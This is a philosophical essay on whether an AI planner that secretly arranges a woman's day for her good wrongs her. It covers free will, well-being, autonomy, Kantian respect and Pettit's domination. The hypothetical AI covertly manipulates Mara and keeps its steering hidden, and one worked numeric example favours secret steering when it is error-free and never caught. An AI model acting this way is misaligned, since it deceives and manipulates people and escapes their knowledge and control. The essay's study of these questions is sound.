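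Yudkowsky's defender of the second reading appeals to Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle in decision theory. You can take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box. Otherwise, it left the box empty. Some people take only the closed box, because they think the predictor would have foreseen it if they had decided otherwise. Others take both, because nothing they do now can change what is in the closed box. People who take both could say the same about the $250, so the table relies on a disputed way of thinking about what would have happened.

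Mara's planner is still there after the bus is late, so it could try again if she snubbed her friend. If it would try again on Wednesday and keep trying until they made up, then whether they ever made up would hardly depend on her answer on Tuesday. If it would accept her refusal, the outcome would depend on her much more, even though the planner predicted her answer perfectly. The case as described could involve either kind of planner, and Tuesday would go the same way with both.

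### Does the helper's reasoning matter?

Yudkowsky raises a difficulty for his own view. Suppose an AI gives Mara a flat million because it predicts that she will earn $999,750 and wants her to end up with exactly $1,999,750. She does the same work and ends up with the same money as she would with the other helper who gives a flat million, but this AI has fixed her total in advance. If she objects only to this AI, she is objecting to the reasoning behind the gift. It may seem unreasonable to ask a helper to get its private reasoning right as well as its actions.

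His main reply is that people sometimes care about how a result comes about. Someone trying to cure cancer shouldn't mind whether she or an AI finds the cure. But people also want to run their own lives, and even a good outcome doesn't satisfy that wish if someone else determined it. He adds that a helper's actions usually reveal its reasoning. For example, an AI probably wouldn't have given someone exactly $250 unless it was trying to bring her up to a million.

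One reader of the essay suggested that the important question is what the helper would have done if the person had worked more or less. On this view, the concern also arises in more familiar cases. An employee who worked hard and won a promotion might be disappointed to learn that her boss would have promoted her even if she had done nothing, because she had thought that her work made a difference.

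### Stable rules

Yudkowsky suggests that a very powerful helper could help people in another way, by improving the general rules of the world they live in, keeping those rules stable and easy to understand, and letting people use them for their own purposes. He compares this with law, where courts follow precedent partly so that people can predict the legal consequences of their actions and plan accordingly. He also points out that although people pray to gods, they don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes, because they know that gravity doesn't adapt to individuals. Instead, they learn how it works and design aeroplanes around it. He presents this approach as a minimum standard for other ways of helping, not necessarily as the best one.

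Mara's planner could have made the buses reliable, put a bench at the stop and kept a public list of open jobs. It could have persuaded her employer to end winter meetings early enough for everyone to walk home in daylight. Mara would know what to expect from these measures and could use or ignore them. But none of them would be likely to bring her friend to the stop on the right morning.

Stable rules may also be harder to make than they sound. Another reader of the essay thought that rules good enough to serve people's complicated interests might be so complex that they would effectively need a mind to run them, and people would then be living under the control of an alien intelligence after all. A helper that can predict as well as Mara's planner raises a further problem. If it puts a bench somewhere because it foresees that the bench will bring these two women together, it is steering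 Mara just as it did with the bus. The proposal avoids this only if the helper chooses rules for their general effects.

Yudkowsky also worries that people who expect reliable help will stop making an effort. Mara's planner avoids this by keeping its help secret, but Yudkowsky rejects that solution. He thinks people can reasonably want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

### Is Mara still free and responsible?

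Philosophers who study free will also discuss manipulation, but they usually mean something far more drastic than a late bus. Their main question is whether free will is compatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Compatibilists think that it is. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, describe an influential argument against them by Derk Pereboom. It uses four cases in which a man called Professor Plum decides to kill a woman called White for selfish reasons:

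- **The button.** Just before Plum thinks about what to do, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic. They know that this will lead him to kill her, which he would not otherwise have done.
- **The program.** Neuroscientists program Plum in advance so that he will grow up to reason in this way and kill her.
- **The upbringing.** An egoistic society gives Plum the same tendencies as he grows up.
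- **The ordinary world.** Plum acquires the same tendencies in a deterministic world in which nobody manipulates him.

In each case, Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility, such as being able to respond to reasons and approving of the desires he acts on. Most people still feel he isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. Pereboom argues that there is no relevant difference between any case and the next, so Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary world either. The philosopher Michael McKenna reasons in the opposite direction. He thinks an open-minded person should start out undecided about whether Plum is responsible in the ordinary world, and should therefore end up undecided about the button case.

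Pereboom's argument doesn't give Mara a special complaint against the planner. If it succeeds, and her world is deterministic, she isn't responsible for making up with her friend, but she wouldn't have been responsible after an accidental delay either. To show that the planner made her less responsible, a critic needs to identify a relevant difference between a planned delay and an accidental one.

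### Reprogramming and ordinary influence

The philosopher Alfred Mele describes a very kind woman called Sally. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, who enjoys killing people and deliberately made himself that way. Sally wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, finds that the desire fits her new values, and kills him that afternoon. Many people think that Chuck is responsible for his killings but Sally isn't responsible for hers. Many also excuse Natalie, another kind woman, who undergoes the same change because of an electromagnetic storm. Nobody manipulated Natalie, so someone else's plan can't be their reason for excusing her. One explanation is that the change bypassed her ability to assess her values and decide which to keep.

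In *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, De Marco and Cyr (2024) compare Sally with a much milder case from Mele. Carl has promised himself to give up snacks for six months, but he feels the urge to eat one a few times a day. He can always resist, though he occasionally gives in. A manipulator then uses subliminal messages to give him about one extra urge a day, and Carl gives in to about 5% of these. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a snack depends on whether the urge came from the manipulator or arose normally. Carl may have good reason to be angry with the manipulator, but he is still responsible for eating the snack.

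Reprogramming changes far more of a person than a subliminal message does, including the values she would use to judge the result. Carl can still resist an urge because he has kept his resolution, whereas Sally has lost the values that would have made her recoil from murder. In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff goes further and argues that an act produced by direct manipulation isn't an exercise of the person's own intentional agency. This is easiest to believe about Plum and the button, where the neuroscientists interfere with the reasoning that leads to his decision.

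Mara is less affected than Carl, because the planner doesn't give her any urge. She meets her friend with the values she had the day before and can use them to decide what to say. If she had insulted her friend, she couldn't have blamed the late bus. In the changed-desire variant, the planner gives her a new longing over several weeks, but she can still ask herself whether she approves of it, so she is closer to Carl than to Sally. A planner that worked on all her desires for years might change her as much as the psychologists changed Sally, and it would be hard to say when the planner had gone too far.

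Some philosophers think it matters whether another agent controls a person, even if that agent leaves the person's values alone. Gideon Yaffe says that "fewer lives are available" to someone whose manipulator would put him back on course if he strayed. This would apply to Mara if the planner were ready to keep trying until she made up with her friend. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias hold that a person is fully responsible for an act only if its causal source lies in her. Roughly, the source is the earlier cause that most reliably predicts the act across changes in circumstances. If rain had been likely to make Mara hurry past her friend, the planner would have foreseen it and adjusted the plan. So the planner's decision may predict the reconciliation better than any decision of Mara's.

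De Marco and Cyr give two reasons to doubt such views. The first comes from a well-known kind of case devised by Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist secretly monitors a man and is ready to make him choose a certain way, but the man makes that choice on his own, so the neuroscientist never intervenes. Fewer possible lives were open to the man, yet he seems fully responsible. So a planner that was merely ready to step in would not make Mara less responsible, and she could be responsible for a reconciliation that would have happened whatever she chose on Tuesday.

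In De Marco and Cyr's other case, an unskilled neurosurgeon tries to turn a kind woman called Nelida into a killer. He succeeds by luck, and his later attempts on other people fail badly. De Marco and Cyr expect that people who excuse Sally will excuse Nelida too, even though the surgeon couldn't reliably control what she would do. If they are right, a manipulated person's responsibility doesn't depend on how well anyone could predict her, and what the manipulator did to her values matters more.

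The same cases bear on whether Mara deserves credit for making up with her friend. De Marco and Cyr describe a version in which the manipulators give Chuck Sally's values, and he then does charitable deeds that would have been unthinkable to him before. Some philosophers think he deserves praise for them, but many people would give him no credit. Mara has a better claim to credit than Chuck, because she already had the warmth she showed at the bus stop and the planner only gave her an occasion to show it.

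Robyn Repko Waller would still give Mara slightly less credit. She thinks a person deserves less praise or blame for an act if someone else intended her to do it and successfully intervened to make it happen. But De Marco and Cyr point out that this would also apply if Carl ate a chocolate bar because a friend suggested it. By the same reasoning, Mara would deserve less credit if her sister had openly talked her into phoning her friend, and few people would think that.

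## Can a person be benefited by means she would refuse?

The planner's defender can point out that Mara gains from her good day, whoever deserves the credit for it. If the bus had broken down by chance, everyone who likes Mara would have been glad for her, and she has the same friend when the planner causes the delay. Someone who could have ended the quarrel by making her wait nine minutes in the cold, and chose not to, might owe her an explanation.

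The philosopher Sarah Conly sides with the planner for a more general reason. According to *Justifying Paternalism* in First Things, she thinks people choose badly, since they overeat, borrow too much and save too little. She would weigh each interference's benefits against its drawbacks, and would even allow coercion, which is a stronger interference than a late bus. Sunstein gives the example of a smoker who desperately wants to quit and might gain a great deal from being manipulated.

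This defence works only if Mara is better off. Whether she is depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it.

### Three accounts of a good life

Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and is free of pain. Mara had a cold wait and an awkward greeting, then an enjoyable conversation, a walk and the prospect of better work. On this view, the secrecy harms her only if she finds out and is upset, so a hedonist would have little advice for the planner beyond keeping its work well hidden.

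Desire theorists think a person's good consists in getting what she wants. Some of them count only the desires she would have if she were well informed. That condition supports the planner's case about the job, which Mara wanted as soon as she heard of it. It could support either side in the friend's case. A fully informed Mara would know how much she was going to enjoy the dinner, but she would also know that someone had delayed her bus to bring it about, and she might want to avoid a dinner arranged that way. Anyone who appeals to her informed desires has to count that desire too.

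In the changed-desire variant, the planner gives Mara a longing for her friend and then satisfies it. This is a problem for the simplest desire theory, which holds that satisfied desires are all that matter. If that were true, a planner could improve her life without limit by making her want whatever was about to happen anyway, such as the arrival of a blue bus. A desire theorist needs a way to discount desires that a helper creates in order to satisfy them.

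Objective-list theorists think that certain things, such as friendship, health and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Mara does well on most such lists. If the list includes knowledge, not knowing something about her own life counts as a loss. If it includes running her own life, she may have lost something there too, especially if the planner would have kept trying until she made up with her friend. But her gain is large, and not knowing why a bus was late is unlikely to outweigh a friendship.

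### The experience machine

Hedonism gives the planner the easiest defence, but the best-known argument against hedonism is a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, which Stephen Law retells in an essay for the John Templeton Foundation. You float in a tank while electrodes give you any experiences you like, such as climbing Everest or meeting an old friend. The machine wipes your memory of entering it, so you believe the experiences are real. You would enjoy this life far more than the one you can otherwise expect. Nozick asks whether you would plug in.

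Law thinks most people would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. Nozick thinks this is because people want real achievements and relationships, and the machine supplies only convincing illusions of them. If he is right, pleasant experiences are not all that makes a life good.

A hedonist can reply that people might refuse the machine for other reasons, such as distrusting it or having children who need them. Law's second case avoids this difficulty because nobody in it has to choose. In the film *The Truman Show*, a man lives from birth on a television set, where actors play his friends and a resentful actress plays his loving wife. Law imagines a twin whose life feels exactly the same but whose wife really loves him. The two men have equal pleasure, yet the twin's life seems much better.

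These cases undermine the claim that what Mara doesn't know can't hurt her, since Truman seems worse off than his twin even before he suspects anything. So the planner's defender can't justify the plan by pointing to her pleasant evening. But nearly everything Mara gained is real. Her friend isn't an actress, and the company does want to hire someone.

Suppose instead that everyone in Truman's town is sincere, and a director only arranges when he runs into them. His wife loves him, though they met because the director closed a road. Many people would still find this disturbing, but the marriage seems worth more to him than the fake one. So illusion is a poor explanation of what Mara might have lost.

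Law also concedes that a pleasant illusion may be better than a miserable reality. He mentions Cypher in *The Matrix*, who betrays his friends to return to a simulated world and forget that it is simulated. So a person may be better off even when a helper does rely on an illusion.

### Amélie and the veto

The heroine of *Amélie* secretly brings together an unlikely couple, who really do fall in love. She also convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to come back before he died. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a draft for a workshop on manipulation, uses her good deeds to argue that secret helpers often fail to benefit anyone.

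The draft is unsigned, but the workshop's web page, Bowling Green State University's *Manipulation (2012)*, lists the philosopher Kate Manne as the draft's author. It appears to be an early version of "Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive", her chapter in the 2014 book *Manipulation: Theory and Practice*. According to the Penn Libraries catalogue, the book has ten chapters, and eight of their authors spoke at the workshop.

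Manne finds Amélie creepy, and thinks the people she helped would have had a fair complaint if they had found out. This is puzzling, because Amélie meant well and most of her schemes seem to have turned out well. Manne resolves the puzzle by doubting that the schemes did turn out well for people who were unwilling.

Manne first distinguishes willingness from appetite. Someone may salivate over a bowl of walnuts but be unwilling to eat them because guests are coming. Someone may also be quite willing to sit through something boring for a person she loves. When Manne says that desires matter to well-being, she means what a person is willing to have happen.

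On the veto power view, love, knowledge and pleasure are only potential goods, which become good for a particular person if she is willing to embrace them. Her willingness is necessary but not sufficient for something to be good for her, so the view doesn't imply that misery is good for someone who perversely wants to be miserable.

Manne asks us to imagine being single and unwilling to have a love affair, perhaps because of a recent break-up or a project that needs full attention. The affair would be pure bliss, and we might not regret it afterwards. Manne thinks it would still not be good for us at present, so a matchmaker who secretly arranged it would not be doing us a favour.

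The veto also covers how others provide a good. Another person is looking for love, but doesn't want her friends to seat her beside a suitable stranger at a strategically timed dinner party. She may find this patronising or awkward, or simply want them to mind their own business. Manne thinks they can't help her this way, even though she wants what they are trying to give her.

If Manne is right, unwanted help leaves a person's well-being unchanged at best. Often it leaves her worse off, by diverting her from what she had rightly judged to be best for her, or by hurting and frightening her when she finds out. On this view, if Mara was unwilling, she gained nothing that the planner's defender could weigh against the offence of secret steering.

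### Is there a simpler explanation?

Manne considers several versions of the view that Amélie acts wrongly but still benefits people. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that we should respect other people's desires much as we respect votes, even if fulfilling them would do those people no good. Manne replies that a person's desires about her own life are unlike votes, because she is the only voter. Manne also doubts that respect requires us to help with a terrible plan. We usually respect people by voicing our concerns and then letting them go ahead.

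Manne finds a general rule against interference more plausible, but she thinks it misidentifies who is wronged. If Frank gives Jane stolen sapphire earrings that she likes very much, he wrongs their owner, and Jane only benefits from the wrong act. If secret helpers merely broke a general rule, the people they helped would be in Jane's position, but Manne thinks those people have been wronged themselves.

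Manne also denies that the fault is always deception. Some American states require a woman to view an ultrasound before an abortion, which Manne considers deeply manipulative even though the image is accurate. The fault also can't be appealing to feelings instead of reasons, since people do that innocently whenever they soothe or amuse each other. Audiences even pay horror film-makers to frighten them. Manne notes that people in these cases are willing, and takes this as further evidence that willingness is what matters.

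She suggests that people normally have standing to complain only if someone has damaged their interests, but on her own view, the best-executed unwanted help leaves the person exactly as well off as before. If damage is necessary for a complaint, that person has none, and the veto power view doesn't explain what it was meant to explain. Kantians would say that you can wrong a person without making her worse off, but then they don't need a special theory of well-being.

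Manne partly fills this gap with an account of the manipulator's attitude. She thinks that manipulative people see others as playthings to be moved about, and that this is a vice even when it does no harm. The attitude may not be deliberate. Werner reads her published chapter as sympathetic to the idea that a manipulator need not be culpable. That would fit Amélie, who has no idea that she is doing anything wrong.

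### When unwanted help seems to help

The main objection to the veto power view is that people seem to benefit from help they didn't want. Suppose the woman who plays on her brother's guilt gets him to the doctor, who finds a cancer early enough to cure it. He would have refused to let her manipulate him, but he seems clearly better off for living thirty more years.

Manne could answer that the brother was willing to be healthy and unwilling only to have his sister work on his guilt. The cure would then count as a benefit, and the guilt would not. But the guest at the dinner party likewise wants love and objects only to the seating plan. If the brother's cure is a benefit, her happy marriage probably is too, and if an objectionable method cancels one benefit, it seems to cancel both.

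Manne makes an exception for emergencies. When a person's interests have "shriveled to a nub", as they may in severe depression, it may be worth overriding them to give her a chance at a better life. This is why she says benevolent manipulation is almost always, rather than always, a bad idea. The exception may cover some people who refuse to see a doctor, but it doesn't cover Mara's planner, since Mara is neither ill nor in danger.

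A further difficulty is that a person may come to want something she didn't want when she received it. Suppose a woman is given an unwanted puppy, and within a month she adores it. Manne would say that the giver changed the woman's interests rather than serving the ones she had. Even if that is right, she is willing to have the dog from then on, so on the veto power view her walks with it can count as good for her. Her life as a whole may then contain more good than it would have without the gift. Similarly, Mara is willing to have her friend back by the time she agrees to dinner.

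The case as described doesn't settle whether she would have been willing to have the planner arrange it. The film also leaves unclear whether Amélie's targets would have welcomed her schemes. Manne calls Amélie presumptuous because she hardly knew them, but doesn't object to surprise parties for people who would presumably enjoy them. Mara's planner doesn't have to presume, because it can predict what she would say if it asked. It doesn't override her veto if she would agree, but if she would refuse, it goes ahead despite that prediction, without Amélie's excuse of ignorance.

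It seems easier to defend the more modest view that the way a good reaches someone can make it less valuable to her without making it worthless. A woman who learns that her friends plotted her marriage might value it slightly less and still count meeting her husband as the best thing that ever happened to her.

### Why outsiders usually get it wrong

John Stuart Mill's argument against interference doesn't depend on any particular theory of well-being. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* cites his claim in *On Liberty* that each of us is "the person most interested in his own well-being" and has far better means of knowing about it than anyone else. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false or may not fit the individual.

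In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) objects that lies, manipulation and paternalistic coercion all replace a person's choices about her own life with those of outsiders, who probably lack critical information. Manipulators also often serve their own interests, as he noted in his earlier essay.

A furniture seller illustrates both problems. He tells a hesitant customer that other people are looking at the sofa, so that she will hurry. He knows his commission, but not how narrow her stairs are or whether her sister is about to give her a sofa. If he gave her the facts and some time, she could weigh them along with what she knows about her own situation, but he rushes her instead.

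This is a strong argument against most manipulators, including most kind ones. The father who makes his daughter cancel her trip to Brazil loves her, but he may be badly wrong about what the trip would mean to her. The profitable day has the opposite problem, because the planner has all the information it needs but stands to earn a fee. Mara happens to gain as much this time, but she would be unwise to rely on that.

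### If the planner knows better

Neither part of the argument applies to Mara's planner on the original day, since it wants her life to go well and predicts her choices perfectly. *Brave New Nudge* considers a similar situation in its reply to Sunstein's paper defending "Choice Engines", AI systems that would steer people towards what they would choose with enough information and no biases, while leaving them free to choose otherwise. If the case for leaving people alone is that they know best, it weakens once a system knows more than they do.

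Part of Mill's argument still survives, because a planner can predict someone's choices without knowing what is good for her. The planner knows that Mara will not phone her friend, but it doesn't follow that her silence is a bias. She may be too proud to call, or she may have concluded that the friendship was bad for her. Cosmos Institute's essay makes this point about Choice Engines, whose makers must decide which of a person's habits are errors and which are preferences. A forecast that Mara will be glad afterwards is useful evidence, but she might be glad because the planner has changed her. We stipulate that the planner has judged her case correctly, but no actual helper can stipulate that about their own judgment.

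Mill also had a reason for leaving people alone that doesn't depend on who knows most. He thought that people develop judgement, perception and even moral preference only by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them. In the essay, someone accepts a Choice Engine's recommendation for every important decision over ten years. Each decision turns out well, but she loses the ability to decide without it. She can still opt out, but she is no longer well placed to know when she should.

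The essay cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice exercises but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. This supports the worry about tools that do people's thinking for them. It is weaker evidence about Mara, because she had to find her own words at the bus stop and decide for herself whether to apply for the job. Secret steering may give her more practice than open advice that she follows without thinking.

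She gets no practice at ringing someone after a quarrel. Because the planner's help is secret, she may also wrongly conclude that waiting works if her quarrels keep getting resolved and good jobs keep turning up without any effort from her. That would leave her badly prepared if the planner ever stopped.

These are real losses, but a planner that cares about her whole life would take them into account. It could leave her to struggle on some days because the practice would do her good. Mill's point about practice is then one more thing for the planner to weigh, unless governing one's own life has a value that no helper can supply. The essay holds that it does, and that a person can be content and successful without being free in Mill's sense. Someone who agrees can count self-government among the things that make a life go well, but must still say how much it matters compared with a friend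 or a job.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the planner being perfect. Suppose an imperfect planner can either steer Mara secretly or advise her openly. Its plans are good for her 90% of the time and bad the other 10%. A good plan that goes ahead raises her well-being by 10 units, and a bad one lowers it by 15. If the planner steers her, there is also a 20% chance that she finds out, and the shock and lost trust would lower her well-being by 20 units whether or not the plan was good.

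The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. For hidden steering it is:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 − 0.2 × 20 = 9 − 1.5 − 4 = 3.5

With open advice, Mara decides. Suppose she follows half of the good advice and a fifth of the bad, and that ignoring advice costs her nothing. The expected value is:

0.9 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 15 = 4.5 − 0.3 = 4.2

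Open advice is slightly better, even though Mara wastes half of the good advice. She makes up for some of this by rejecting most of the bad advice, which is Mill's point about what people know of their own lives. Advice also leaves her nothing to discover. If we take away the planner's errors, the risk of discovery or both, the order changes:

| Planner's errors | Chance of discovery | Hidden steering | Open advice |
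|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 10% | None | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| None | 20% | 6 | 5 |
| None | None | 10 | 5 |

A planner that makes no mistakes and never gets caught does twice as much good by steering as by advising. Steering also does more good if the planner meets only one of those conditions. With these numbers, the welfare argument against manipulators works only if they both make mistakes and sometimes get caught. Different numbers could strengthen or weaken the argument. For instance, if discovery reduced Mara's welfare by 30 instead of 20, advice would do more good than steering by an error-free planner with a 20% chance of exposure, by 5 to 4.

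Manne denies the table's assumption that a good plan is worth the same to Mara however it comes about. If Mara would refuse secret help, then on the veto power view the 10 becomes 0, so even the perfect planner's steering is worth nothing, while advice is worth 5. On the more modest view, the secret method takes away only part of the value, and the perfect planner should prefer steering as long as that part is less than half.

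A planner that perfectly predicts whether Mara will follow advice can advise her when she will and steer her only when she won't. This halves the steering and keeps the expected value at 10. In some of the remaining cases, she would agree that she ought to phone her friend but keep putting it off, so delaying the bus helps her do what she already thinks best. In others, she would consider the advice and reject it. If the planner delays the bus then, it is putting its own judgement of her good above hers, and predicting her choices perfectly doesn't show that its judgement is better.

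## What could be wrong with hidden steering that does no harm?

Suppose the planner is right about Mara and never gets caught. She has her friend back, she gets the job, and nothing about the day ever upsets her. If manipulation were wrong only because of the harm it does, she would have no complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds few if any defenders of that view. Just showing that employees retire richer doesn't settle whether a nudge wrongly manipulated them into saving more. Harm can make manipulation worse, as when it keeps someone in an abusive relationship, but most people think something else can be wrong with it too.

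Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with hidden steering that does no harm. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that no single fault, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation, and concludes that manipulation isn't pro tanto wrong. Even if he is right, Mara's case may involve one of these faults, so we need to check it for each of them.

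### Who made Mara's decisions?

The most common complaint is that manipulation takes away some of a person's control over her own life. Mara should decide for herself whether to forgive a friend, but by Monday night the planner had already settled that she would.

In an influential 2005 paper, the philosopher Sarah Buss argued that autonomy has little to do with why we shouldn't manipulate each other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her argument, a manipulator usually depends on the target to make a choice, so he can't have taken the target's choices away. This fits Mara's case well, because the planner needed her to say hello and agree to dinner herself.

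Buss also denies that an autonomous person would want to be free of all manipulation. She thinks manipulation and deception are common in human life and often harmless or even valuable. Her main example is courtship. A man who is falling in love may hide how nervous he is, choose a restaurant with flattering light and wait a day before answering a message. A woman who insisted on a sober statement of his merits would miss much of what people enjoy about falling in love. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, also calls manipulation pervasive, and he even counts soothing another person's insecurities by non-rational means, so that they can get along, as manipulation.

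Courtship does less to justify Mara's planner than it seems to, because people on a date know that the other person is trying to charm them, and they usually do the same in return. A defender of autonomy can say that this kind of manipulation isn't wrongful because an autonomous person accepts it. Mara hasn't accepted being manipulated, because she doesn't know that anyone is arranging her day.

Buss's point that the target still chooses is harder to answer. One reply is that false beliefs and pressure reduce a person's autonomy even when she makes the final choice, because they make it harder for her to achieve her own ends. But the planner used neither. Someone who thinks Mara lost autonomy must say that autonomy includes some control over which choices come up, and when. A minister may make every decision that reaches her desk and still be controlled by the secretary who decides what reaches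 it. Mara's planner played the secretary's role for a day. However, the minister is entitled to set her own agenda, whereas Mara never controlled who turned up at her bus stop, so the planner took over more from chance than from her.

Manipulation can even protect someone's autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has freely decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away, perhaps by pretending to need her company every evening. He seems to be supporting her decision, but it would be better for him to help her honestly if he could. So something seems wrong with his method, even though it leaves her more autonomous.

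Defenders of the autonomy account can say the friend does nothing wrong. Or they can say he reduces her autonomy for a few evenings but increases it over the years, so his act is wrong in one respect but justified overall. The second reply won't satisfy people who think we must not undermine someone's autonomy even to increase it later.

The planner resembles this friend if Mara had only been putting off the phone call after the quarrel. If she had decided that the friendship was over, the planner acted more like someone who arranges for the woman to run into her former partner. An observer could see the same events on Tuesday in either case.

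### Operating a person

Another objection concerns how the planner treats Mara, whether or not her autonomy suffers. Mills thinks that a manipulator is interested in reasons only as "causal levers", so a bad reason is as useful to him as a good one if it works. Noggle uses the same image and gives the example of B. F. Skinner, the psychologist famous for his work on conditioning. Skinner's students supposedly agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and before long he was lecturing from the hallway. The students didn't lie to Skinner or do him any obvious harm, but they operated him like a machine.

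The idea that hidden steering is disrespectful owes a lot to Kant. According to the philosopher Thomas Hill, Kant's discussion of respect contains the view that we should try to reason with other people instead of using nonrational techniques on them. The planner didn't try to reason with Mara about her friend. It had her spend nine minutes in the cold because it predicted that this would get her talking.

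Taken strictly, this rule would forbid far too much. Kant seems to have had a very intellectual idea of a rational agent, and if we must always treat people as such agents, we may never appeal to their feelings. Living with other people is also hard without using what we know about how they react. A teacher opens the window when the class gets drowsy, and a host seats a shy guest next to a talkative one without first giving the guest reasons to talk.

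A Kantian can reply that Kant only forbade treating people *merely* as means. The host would explain the seating plan if the guest asked, and would change it if he objected. Mara can't ask the planner anything, because she doesn't know it exists. On this reading, the planner was disrespectful because it used the cold without ever having to answer to her, not simply because it used the cold.

### Imposing a kind end

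In Renzo's 2025 account, a manipulator uses the target's ability to think and decide for the manipulator's own ends, so Renzo doesn't think that manipulators treat people like machines. This makes manipulation a special form of what Kant forbade, since it uses the capacity that Kant thought we must respect.

Iago is an easy case for Renzo because he makes Othello's reasoning serve a purpose Othello would hate. But the planner's only purpose is to do Mara good. Renzo's answer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that even when I manipulate you benevolently, I am "still imposing my end on you". Mara's end may be to have her friend back, while the planner's end is to ensure that she does. These ends differ because Mara is free to postpone hers, give it up or pursue it clumsily. The planner cares about her happiness but doesn't leave her to decide whether and how to pursue it.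 *Threatening Happiness* (2025) quotes Kant's line "No one can coerce me to be happy in his way". Kant was writing about coercion, but Renzo's objection applies even to someone who makes me happy in my own way, without force.

This need not condemn ordinary help. A man who helps his neighbour carry a pram upstairs has adopted the goal of getting her upstairs, but she can tell him that she would rather manage alone, so he hasn't imposed anything. Help she doesn't know about is a better test, because she can't decline it. Suppose he gets up early and grits the icy pavement outside her door without asking her. Renzo can still acquit him, because the man's plan doesn't work by getting her to decide anything. She was going to walk to work anyway, and now she won't slip. The planner, by contrast, needed Mara to decide to speak to her friend.

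The case is harder when a friend leaves a job advertisement on Mara's kitchen table without a word. His plan works only if she reads it and decides to apply, and he may be quite sure that she will. Yet it would be absurd to say he imposed an end on her. The natural explanation is that he helped her respond to her reasons, while Renzo's manipulator interferes with a person's efforts to do so. But that explanation seems to clear the planner too, since Mara reasoned just as well at the bus stop.

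So Renzo faces a dilemma. If imposing an end requires interfering with someone's reasoning, the planner probably hasn't imposed one. But if interference isn't required, the friend with the advertisement has imposed an end. Renzo's argument works much better against the false message, where the planner gives Mara a falsehood and leaves her to reason from it.

### Looking for Mara's mistake

Noggle (2025) gives a simpler explanation, that if manipulation works by inducing mistakes, it is bad because mistakes are bad. This explains how manipulation can be wrong even when it does no harm. Barnhill's heart patient benefits from his medicine, but the flirtatious nurse leads him to take it for a silly reason.

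Suppose instead that Mara takes her friend's appearance at the stop that morning as fate, and agrees to dinner because of it. She would be making a mistake, since even a chance meeting isn't a sign, and this one was arranged. If the planner had foreseen her mistake and relied on it, it would have manipulated her on Noggle's account, however well the dinner went. In the original case she makes no such mistake.

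Even when the target of manipulation makes a mistake, critics doubt that the mistake explains what is wrong with the manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people often experience manipulation as a violation. A hiker who misreads a map is annoyed with himself, but he doesn't feel violated. Mara might well feel violated if she discovered the plan, even though she could find nothing wrong with her reasoning. Noggle could reply that she would be reacting to something other than manipulation, such as the planner's opinion of her or its power over her.

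### Thinking one knows better

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin's account of paternalism suggests that the problem might be the helper's opinion of the person he steers. In a 2000 essay, she argued that someone acts paternalistically when he puts his own judgement or agency in place of another person's, on a matter that is properly hers, because he thinks his own is better. Stokke, in *Paternalistic Lying and Deception*, notes that on Shiffrin's view he need not be trying to benefit her. The act is paternalistic because he acts on a low opinion of her competence, whether or not she gains. Sunstein similarly includes an insult to people's dignity among the Kantian objections to manipulation.

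The planner has a low opinion of Mara in one respect, since it believes that she will never ring her friend if left to herself. Holding that opinion doesn't insult her if it is true, but Shiffrin objects to acting on such an opinion in the other person's place, which is worse than holding it. A chess grandmaster who sees that a beginner is about to lose his queen can fairly say so, but if the grandmaster reaches across and moves the piece, the beginner can fairly object.

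Mara's planner is more like a grandmaster who coughs so that a beginner looks at the board again than one who moves the beginner's piece for him. The beginner still makes his own move, and a better one. If he later learned that the cough was deliberate, he might be grateful or a little humiliated, but it would be strange for him to think that someone had taken over his game. So the late bus seems only a slight insult to Mara.

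The secrecy makes the insult to Mara somewhat worse, because she can't respond to it. Stokke discusses an example from Danny Scoccia in which a father pays his teenage son $50 for each random drug test he passes. The son happily accepts, since he says he would stay off drugs anyway. The father thinks he is sincere but doubts that he could resist pressure from his friends. Scoccia considers this paternalistic even though it doesn't interfere with the son's choices. But the son knows about the arrangement, so he can argue, refuse the money or prove his father wrong. Mara might have liked the chance to prove that she could pick up the phone, but the planner never told her that it doubted her.

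### The kindly master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit would worry more about the planner's power than its opinions. He holds that a person is dominated, and therefore unfree, if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in her choices. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave can do what he likes only because the master happens to let him.

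Mara's planner can delay her bus or move her meetings at any time, and she can't stop it. On Tuesday it used this power to help her, but she depends on it to use that power well every other day too. This dependence would explain why some people still feel uneasy when they hear how well her Tuesday went.

However, Mara would have the same complaint on a day when the planner did nothing. If it dominates her whether or not it uses its power, then Pettit's account explains what is wrong with having a planner, but not what is wrong with the planner delaying her bus. His supporters can answer that the secrecy helps to keep the power unchecked. Passengers can complain to a bus company that delays buses, compare its service with the timetable and vote for politicians who will regulate it, but they can't do any of this with a planner they have never heard of.

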